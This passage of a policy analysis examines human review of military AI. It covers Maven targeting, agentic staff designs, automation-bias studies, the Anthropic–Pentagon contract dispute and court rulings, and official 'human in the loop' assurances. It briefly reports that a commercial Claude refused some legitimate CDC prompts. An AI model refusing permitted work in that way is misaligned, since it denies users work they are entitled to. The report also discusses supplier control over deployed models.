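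Probasco reports that Army leaders want to go well beyond 1,000 targets a day and have firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A single cell of 20 people making all of them would have 72 seconds of staff time for each, though many dismissals would need less. The corps held a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023. According to the Field Artillery Association, its purpose was to check whether the corps' data was ready, so it may not have tested whether the decisions were good.

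According to the same account, the corps could complete its review of a sensitive target within two hours. That figure is elapsed time, and several reviews can run at once, but it suggests how long the corps needs when it considers a target difficult.

### The case for a smaller staff

The fullest public argument for shrinking headquarters is a CSIS report, *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025). It argues that the present staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow and too large, and that China plans to attack US command networks early in a war. The report says a small, dispersed staff working through agents would be harder to destroy and could revise plans faster. The survival argument is strong and doesn't depend on how good the agents are, because a headquarters with hundreds of people and their vehicles, radios and generators is hard to hide.

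Strohmeyer, who co-wrote *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, and CDAO paid for the work, according to the report's official page. Both have a stake in its conclusions. The report recommends, among other things, that CDAO run a multiyear series of wargames on new staff designs.

Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three such designs:

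| Design | What the agents do | What people do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each staff section has its own agent, and the agents exchange data | A small team in each section reviews the agents' conclusions before the commander gets them | 3.59 |
| Relational | Competing groups of agents each run a whole planning cycle within seconds | The commander, or a very small command group, chooses among the results | 3.90 |
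| Adaptive | Planning agents and operations agents keep revising the options | A small staff guides the planning agents, and the commander decides | 4.39 |

These scores are language models' estimates, and no staff planned an operation to test them. The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, military history and sociology into Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant. They had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini develop the staff designs and rate how each would perform against a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and landing. About ten experienced officers in each of three workshops then discussed the models' answers.

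The report calls these results "only illustrative", which is fair, but it also lists as a key finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than larger legacy ones. The scores can't support that claim because they only compare the three new designs with one another. Testing it would require at least one present-day staff working on the same problem.

The Networked Staff, the design with the most explicit human review, also scored lowest. People act as expert reviewers in this design, and Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that this check could slow the flow of data. The models marked the design down mainly for poor coordination, so the review itself may not have lowered its score much. ChatGPT did, however, criticize the Relational Staff for human bottlenecks. Jensen writes in *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (American University, 2025),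 his own account of the research, that the best design "kept humans in the loop". All three designs do that in some sense, but they differ greatly in how many people examine an option before it reaches the commander.

Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that agents could generate more options than a small staff can absorb, and that the staff could tire of deciding. Officers also learn a great deal from the slow work of planning, and they may lose that knowledge if agents do it. Jensen and Strohmeyer think human discretion might prevent escalation in the early days of a blockade, as it did during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They want officers who can audit an agent's recommendation and take over when the network fails. Those tasks require the knowledge officers gain from planning, so a headquarters that cuts junior planning posts may later struggle to fill senior ones.

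There is little evidence about which jobs AI might replace. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, a study by the think tank SCSP, concludes that AI is transforming "tasks, not jobs". Its survey of combat officers' peacetime work had only 16 respondents, recruited through LinkedIn, and the study presents its results as a hypothesis. A headquarters can also lose reviewers through ordinary policy decisions, as happened with CENTCOM's civilian-harm team before the Iran campaign.

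### How people respond to wrong advice

Time for review helps only if reviewers use it to question the machine's output, and automation bias is the main reason to doubt that they will. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment on this bias. Horowitz also led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.

They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia:

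1. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as the shape of the tail, and practiced five times with feedback.
2. They then saw ten more aircraft, partly hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one.
3. **After giving an answer, they usually received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.** The advice was right or wrong at random.
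4. They could keep their answer or change it.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with some background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The pattern is plausible, but the figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to follow advice more than bias.

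In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, where Samotin works. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

Those percentages make the problem look smaller than it was. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and an AI gave the advice in four of the nine possible conditions, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to have calculated the percentages from all of those rounds, although the advice was wrong in only about half of them. When they looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets still did much better than civilians, giving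 in 8.3 percent of the time compared with 18.2 percent.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure may overstate distrust of algorithms, because it seems to count anyone who received correct advice and did not switch, including people whose first answer was already right. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so many of these "rejections" may have been agreement. The study acknowledges that it can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

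Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower error rate. But the civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also better at identifying the aircraft in the first place. Headquarters officers, who have more experience but sleep less, could do better or worse than the cadets.

The most important feature of the experiment for Maven is that everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. In MSS the label is already on the image, so an analyst may see the model's answer before forming any view. That probably makes a wrong label harder to reject. A command could copy the experiment by hiding the label on a sample of images until the analyst has entered an answer. This would take extra time, but it would show how often analysts and the model disagree.

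The experiments covered only wrong advice, so they can't show how people respond when a machine fails to give a needed warning, the failure some CENTCOM staff described after Minab. The adviser also wasn't an LLM, which could have added a fluent explanation for its wrong answer. The Army War College team that built on Donovan's unworkable plan is a closer example, but it is one anecdote.

Better software may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 labels, and an alert analyst catches 160 of them. A better model makes only 50 mistakes, but the analyst has come to trust it and catches ten, so 40 still get through. The better model could still be worth having because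 the analyst has fewer false alarms to handle, but the gain in safety is smaller than one would expect from its accuracy.

### Patriot and Aegis

Training and rules can reduce or worsen automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares two air-defense systems with similar functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can fire automatically at threats that meet set conditions unless an operator stops them. Aegis crews can turn on several automatic identification functions separately or together, while Patriot has a single automatic identification mode.

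The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics found that the Army's Patriot training emphasized rote drills over judgment. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In a review, the Defense Science Board blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays and operating procedures.

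According to CSET, in some of these incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. But the operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system. These incidents are the strongest historical evidence that requiring human confirmation does not ensure careful review.

People can also be wrong to reject a machine's output. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, its crew, under extreme stress, had overridden an Aegis system that identified the aircraft correctly. A rule telling operators to distrust the machine would not have helped.

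*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) puts more of the blame for such accidents on how the military buys software. In one Patriot failure, the computer lost precision as it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system that long. Ding traces the accident to a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors.

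On that theory, Maven has an advantage because the 18th Airborne Corps and its developers worked together in 90-day cycles, and operators switched off algorithms when they noticed the accuracy falling. But the count of 20 people excludes those developers, among others.

### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of automation have a good reply to most of these worries. They say software takes over the drudgery and leaves people more time for judgment. Rose, an operations and plans officer at the corps, told Breaking Defense that the tools keep staff from "grinding on an Excel sheet" and let them "actually think". Drew Cukor's estimate of the time analysts used to lose collecting data supports this argument. Probasco notes that without MSS, staff do much of the work of requesting permission and matching munitions by hand, which creates its own errors.

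Whether people get that extra time depends on what the command does with it. Take a cell of 20 people that handles 100 targets a day, which gives it 144 minutes of staff time for each. It spends 120 minutes gathering data and 24 minutes reviewing. New software then cuts the gathering to 12 minutes. The command can use the saving in several ways:

| Choice | Staff | Targets a day | Review time per target |
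|---|---|---|---|
| Review more carefully | 20 | 100 | 132 minutes |
| Strike more targets | 20 | 400 | 24 minutes |
| Cut the staff | 5 | 100 | 24 minutes |
| Strike many more targets | 20 | 1,000 | 2.4 minutes |

The software is equally good in every row, but review time rises in only one. Advocates often promise more careful thought along with more targets and fewer people, but beyond a certain point, time used to produce more targets or reduce staff is no longer available for careful thought. It is likewise unclear whether the planning time that Scale AI says Thunderforge saves would go to review, more output or staff cuts.

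Tools that reduce mental load can also encourage people to hand over their judgment, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. An analyst who gathers data by hand sometimes notices an odd date or a missing image. That benefit is hard to measure, and keeping all the manual work to preserve it would take a lot of analysts' time.

The Pentagon could test the reply with a few measurements, most of which would reveal nothing about particular targets:

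- the staff-hours spent on gathering and on review for each target, before and after a command adopts the software;
- the share of proposed targets that reviewers reject, and whether it falls on busy days;
- the share of planted errors that reviewers find when they have 3, 15 or 60 minutes per target;
- the number of review posts a headquarters has a year before and a year after the change.

If automation does free people for judgment, reviewers should spend more time on each target and find more of the planted errors. A fall in rejections would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the software is proposing better targets or that reviewers are checking less. The planted errors would help distinguish between these explanations.

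Testing could start with the wargames that Jensen and Strohmeyer propose, in which rival staff designs would face the same scenarios, with annual reports to Congress. Adding a present-day staff and a set of planted errors would show whether 20 people with agents can find the mistakes that a larger staff finds, and how many minutes they need.

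## Contract terms as limits on military use

The Pentagon decides how many people check an agent's work, but the company that supplies the model can also require human involvement through its contract. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. The exclusion appears to still be in force as of early December. Neither limit barred Claude from planning operations or recommending targets for a person to approve, so keeping the limits would have changed little for Maven or a planning agent.

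### How a contract can require a person

An LLM supplier's contract can require a human operator where Pentagon policy does not. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them. Suppose they approve a drone that uses an LLM to choose and strike targets without an operator. If the supplier's contract forbids that use, the Pentagon must find another model or have an operator select the targets.

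A contractual limit on military use depends on the supplier's ability to enforce it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, its version for national security agencies, scored prompts for risk but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor or the press.

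### What Anthropic's limits covered

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement, one of four the Pentagon made with leading AI companies, was to run for two years. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept the two prohibitions.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy and lists operational planning, simulation and intelligence analysis among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

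The statement does not mention target recommendations, but its definition excludes any recommendation that an officer can reject. Anthropic's limit required a human decision but set no standard for how carefully the person made it, so a commander who approved Claude's list of 40 targets in ten minutes would have complied.

### From negotiation to exclusion

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft wording about those two restrictions. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9 then required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

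On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defense requires. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

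At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The strikes on Iran began the next day.

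Michael's four-page risk memo came afterward, dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument against such limits is that voters can remove a president who misuses military AI but have no such power over a software company's executives. If every supplier added its own conditions, commanders would also have to keep track of many private rules during a war.

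In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders indicated at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He said this would be unworkable if a missile were eight minutes away. Anthropic maintained that operational decisions belong to the military and that its limits concerned only broad areas of use.

Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He cited an executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The company gave unrebutted evidence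 that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

The government later shifted to a better version of the argument, about future models. Anthropic trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot use an old one forever. A supplier could build its own policy views into an update, and testers might miss the change. Even well-meant restrictions can interfere with government work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

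Anthropic's first argument, made by Amodei, is that frontier models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. The warning deserves weight because a developer has seen its model fail in testing. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but Amodei said the Pentagon did not accept.

The company also argues that limiting use to what is "lawful" leaves gaps. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI might be able to assemble such records into a profile of every citizen, which an analyst could never do. Legislators wrote the existing rules when this was impractical, so obeying them does not guarantee the protection people expect.

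These arguments conflict less than the public quarrel suggests. The Pentagon is entitled to refuse a product that comes with conditions. Anthropic accepted this and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But that right does not justify ordering contractors to end even their civilian business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's reliability argument also bears on the uses it allowed. If a model is too unreliable to strike a target on its own, its recommendations are acceptable only if people catch its mistakes. People sometimes miss them, as the Army War College team did when it built on an unworkable AI plan.

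### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
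| Early ruling | Suspended the government's actions on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain |

The courts disagree largely because they use different definitions. Judge Rita Lin in California found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The D.C. majority did not need one because it read the 2018 law as making a supplier's motive irrelevant. It accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but held that the company still shapes how Claude behaves. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down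 and causing operations to fail.

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that this violated the First Amendment. The D.C. majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Both views have some support. The Pentagon had demanded the term for months, but in his memo Michael also held Anthropic's statements to the press against the company.

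At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair worry about any LLM, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other LLMs, so replacing it with one of them would not remove the risk.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. ruling. In her view, the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

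Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again.

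### Replacing Claude in Maven

The removal order affected every assistant and automated function in Maven that ran on Claude. The 180 days ended around September 1, but Vincent reported that month that the target was October, so the removal seems to have taken longer than ordered. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the October date.

Before the Pentagon puts a new Claude model into operational use, its testers and cloud providers run security tests and compare the model's answers with earlier results and with human responses. A replacement from another company presumably needs similar tests, in addition to the work of connecting it. The tools that commands built themselves also have to be retested.

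Suppose a command replaces Claude in 30 Maven functions and tests each one on 100 old reports. Checking the 3,000 answers at two minutes each would take one person 100 hours. A function that pulls place names from reports may work as well as before, but one that summarizes intelligence may start dropping caveats that Claude kept. A rushed replacement could therefore introduce new errors while officers still rely on their experience with the old model.

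### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the same day as Trump's order. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also claims that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's.

The contract prohibits less than the red lines do. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to control every weapon, a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that the clause does not cover an autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved.

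| Use of the model | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank targets for a commander to approve | Probably does not apply | Allowed | Allowed |
| Select and strike targets in an approved autonomous weapon | Allowed | Barred | Probably allowed by the clause, though OpenAI says its cloud setup prevents it |
| Do the same in a weapon that lacks a required approval | Barred | Barred | Barred |

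The contract also bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions that need a human decision-maker's approval "under the same authorities". Of the published clauses, this one comes closest to covering targeting software. It would stop an agent from replacing a commander whose approval the rules require, but the agent could still write the target list that the commander approves. Like the weapons clause, the clause only restates existing requirements for human control.

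OpenAI maintains that its contract locks in today's standards even if the government later changes them. That could matter because NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. But the contract gives the directive's 2023 date only in the sentence on testing. The human-control clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the two sides could disagree about which version applies.

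As amended on March 2, the agreement does prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans with commercially purchased data, which addresses part of the legal gap that Amodei described. OpenAI also has technical safeguards that Anthropic lacked. It runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software and can update the classifiers that check for prohibited uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances assist the government, but their role is not to review targets.

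The cloud restriction makes it harder to put a model aboard a drone that may lose its connection. It does little to limit an agent that ranks targets for a headquarters, since that agent can run in a data center. The Pentagon also seems to have given OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, even though the Pentagon has warned about suppliers interfering in operations. It may trust OpenAI more because the company accepted the lawful-use term.

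OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The January strategy applies to all AI contracts, so the other firms that joined the classified networks in May probably accepted similar language on lawful use, though their technical safeguards may differ.

Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier that wanted to require a second reader for target lists, or a minimum time to review them, would now have to consider that risk. Congress could make either requirement law, and it would then apply no matter which company supplied the model.

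## What officials mean by "human in the loop"

Few limits remain in suppliers' contracts, so the public mostly has to rely on officials' word that people control what military AI does. Officials or suppliers have given some assurance about each main program, often using phrases such as "human in the loop". None of the six main assurances specifies how long a person has to decide or whether anyone records a refusal. The Pentagon has also claimed that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop, but the directive's text does not require this.

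### The assurances

An unnamed Pentagon official made the broadest promise, telling NOTUS that department policies include "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The statement does not define a critical decision. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions".

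CENTCOM's version is more specific. Admiral Cooper said in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Cooper made a broader claim at a later briefing, saying after a description of how AI sifts information that humans were "always in the loop in this process". That can't be literally true, because people could not read everything Maven processes in a day, so Cooper probably meant that people use the results.

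The Department of War wrote in its launch notice for Agent Network that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

Scale AI's *Thunderforge AI for American Defense* promises agent workflows "always under human oversight". DIU's solicitation had asked for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment", DefenseScoop reported. Neither the supplier's promise nor the request to bidders binds the headquarters that use the system.

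Officials mainly promised that GenAI.mil would be secure. Hegseth introduced it as "a secure generative AI platform" in an email that Lopez quoted. The clearest wording on review, that a user "is supposed to review" an agent's draft before submitting it, is Breaking Defense's paraphrase rather than a quotation from an official.

### Five questions

It helps to compare these assurances by which decision each one covers, who makes it, what that person sees, how long they have, and whether they can in practice refuse and leave a record of the refusal. The table uses only the wording of each assurance.

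| Assurance | Which decision | Which person | What they see | Time to decide | Refusal and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon official | "Critical operational decisions", undefined | "A human" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hegseth | Lethal decisions | "Humans" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CENTCOM | What to shoot, and when | "Humans" | Not stated | Not stated | People can decide not to shoot; record not stated |
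| Agent Network | "Every decision" | Commanders | "Clearly presented options" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Thunderforge | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GenAI.mil | Whether to submit a draft | The user | The agent's output | Not stated | Not stated |

Officials give times for the AI's work but not for human review. Cooper said that AI turns hours or days of work into seconds, and the Agent Network notice promises options "within seconds". In a sworn declaration, Cameron Stanley said that AI had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That averages about one target every three minutes, but many people can review targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target.

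In an interview carried by SpaceWar, a vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign asked to what extent people review the listed targets before authorizing strikes. The campaign opposes autonomous weapons, but a supporter of Maven would also need that answer to show that the system is working well.

"Oversight", the term used for Thunderforge, is also weaker than "in the loop". Just Security says a human in the loop roughly corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon, where an operator selects the target. A human on the loop supervises and can step in, but the machine does not wait for their approval. A planner who reads the agents' report in the morning could be overseeing them in this second sense, even if the agents ran all night without a pause.

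### Approving a strike and checking the intelligence

Cooper's promise was almost certainly true of the strike on the school in Minab. Commanders normally approve every target, and nothing published suggests that a machine gave the order. The reported failure was in the intelligence, which still listed the building as military years after it had become a school. Human approval of every target doesn't prevent this kind of error if nobody has checked the intelligence.

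Officials' early description of the strike as human error has the same problem. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that human error is hard to separate from targeting systems, because those systems shape how people process intelligence. This is reasonable about targeting in general, but it doesn't show that Maven affected this file.

Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system's output. Knowing that a human made the decision would do little to answer that. Investigators would need to know what was in the file, how old it was and what the staff did to check it.

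### Choosing options and framing them

Whether Agent Network's assurance is accurate depends on what "select" means. Suppose the agents go through 600 detections and show a commander three rocket launchers, and the commander picks one to strike. In ordinary English, the commander selected the target. But Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", and the agents did much of the identifying and set aside 597 detections that the commander never saw.

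Under the directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its software points out targets and an operator chooses among them. If the same logic applies to Agent Network, the Pentagon's statement that it doesn't autonomously select targets is probably accurate.

The promise that commanders are in charge of "every decision" is harder to defend. In this example, the commander made the final choice, but nobody asked the commander about the 597 that were left out. The promise is true only if "every decision" means the final choice, which is a small part of the work.

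In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part article from National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that ranking, framing and narrowing information limits a person's independent judgment before they start to deliberate. They write that early AI tools for intelligence and surveillance have already had this effect, but they give no example. Human staffs also narrow a commander's choices, though a commander can question staff more easily than an agent's filter.

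### Responsibility and judgment

The official who spoke to NOTUS added that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". That makes people accountable for mistakes but doesn't mean that anyone checked for them. A commander can be fully responsible for a strike without having examined the target, just as an officer who signs for 60 rifles is responsible if one goes missing, even if the officer never counted them.

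Expecting to answer for a mistake gives people a reason to be careful, but only if investigators can later find out what happened. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If investigators can't establish whether AI was used, they can't judge whether a commander was right to rely on it.

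Better records are technically possible. Scale AI advertises agent software in which "every human decision is captured". The company says this is meant to feed a system that learns from the decisions, but an inspector could use the same log to see who rejected a recommendation and when.

### What Directive 3000.09 does and doesn't require

In the same statement, the Pentagon official cited Directive 3000.09 for the claim that, with autonomous capabilities, "a human operator has always been in the loop". A Pentagon official gave CNN the same sentence when Lyngaas asked for the latest legal guidance on using AI in war.

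The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop". It requires weapon designs to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own, which means it does not require an operator's decision for every engagement.

One of two more generous readings of the official's claim is that it describes practice. Just Security finds no reports that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it notes that the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. The claim could then be roughly true of the weapons in use, but because of how the military has chosen to operate rather than because of a rule in the directive.

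The other reading is that a person counts as "in the loop" if they switched the system on, which makes the phrase too weak to reassure anyone. By that standard, a soldier who buried a land mine, a weapon the directive excludes, would be in the loop. Retired Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak told Task & Purpose that a land mine, once in place, cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall.

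Annett and Giordano make a similar mistake when they write that the directive "mandates human involvement in all operational engagement(s) of AI-based systems". The directive does not require this, and it covers only weapon systems, so most planning and intelligence software falls outside it. They may mean involvement broadly, because the same passage mentions people who design, authorize and monitor a system. The views in the article are their own, not the university's or the Pentagon's.

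This matters most for planning agents. Readers who believe a blanket rule already exists have little reason to ask for one, and might not notice if the Pentagon weakened the actual standard when it revises the directive. Retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula accurately described that standard to Task & Purpose as whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

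The Senate's defense bill would come somewhat closer to the rule the official described, since NOTUS reports that the bill's human-judgment standard would apply when the military uses AI to plan attacks. The bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

### The case for loose wording

Missions differ so much that a single detailed rule could do harm. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. If an analyst had to confirm each threat warning first, a crew might fly into a missile's range while waiting. It makes sense to spend more time checking targets, because a false target can get other people killed, while a false warning might only send the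 crew on a detour.

Officials also have reason to keep the details of their review secret. If an enemy knew that CENTCOM spent 40 minutes reviewing each new launcher, its crews could move their launchers every 30 minutes. If it knew which sources reviewers trusted, it could plant false reports in them.

Commanders also have a legal duty to minimize civilian casualties as far as is feasible, whatever technology they use, and military lawyers advise them. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that critics overlook the process in which analysts verify intelligence, legal teams review targets and commanders make the final decision. That description is more informative than any of the official assurances because it separates the three jobs. But it describes how the process should work, and in Minab the verification step seems to have failed.

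Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain. Hegseth's statement that "we follow the law" could therefore be true whether a command spends an hour or a minute checking each AI recommendation, although a command that spends only a minute would find it harder to show that it took feasible precautions.

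These are good reasons for a flexible rule and for keeping some procedures secret, but weaker reasons for a promise with the word "always" in it. If the right amount of human judgment depends on the mission, officials could say so and give an example of a decision that gets more of it.

### A promise that someone could check

The Pentagon already publishes the phases of its targeting cycle and the kinds of staff who work on each. It could probably add these details without helping an enemy:

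- the post, though not the name, of the person who must check an AI-generated target;
- whether that person must open the underlying sources, or may rely on a summary;
- whether they see the date of the newest image and a mark on anything a model produced;
- whether they can remove a target, and who can overrule them;
- the number of targets that reviewers removed during a finished campaign.

Current review times, the sensors used to identify a particular target, and the thresholds at which agents flag a finding should stay secret. A median review time for a whole campaign, published a year later, would be much less sensitive.

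An assurance built from these details could read like this:

> When an AI system finds, ranks or recommends a target, an intelligence analyst who did not nominate it checks it against the underlying sources and the newest available image before US forces strike. The analyst can remove the target, and only the approving commander can restore it, in writing. The system records the sources opened, the date of the image, the time spent and the decision. Commanders may skip the check only when waiting would endanger lives, and must record why. Every six months the inspector general examines a random sample of strikes and publishes the share with incomplete records, the number of targets removed and the number of checks skipped.

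This draft specifies the decision, who makes it and what that person sees. It also lets the analyst refuse, and a refusal leaves a record. It sets no minimum review time because targets differ, but it lets an inspector find out how long the analyst took.

It would also be practical. Spending ten minutes on each of the 2,000 targets in Stanley's declaration would take about 333 hours, which seven analysts on 12-hour shifts could cover in four days. Hard targets would need longer, but a command could check many of them before the campaign began.

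The sample could be fairly small. If 5 percent of strikes had incomplete records, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such strike. The inspector general would need a larger sample to estimate that percentage accurately, and would need access to classified files in either case.

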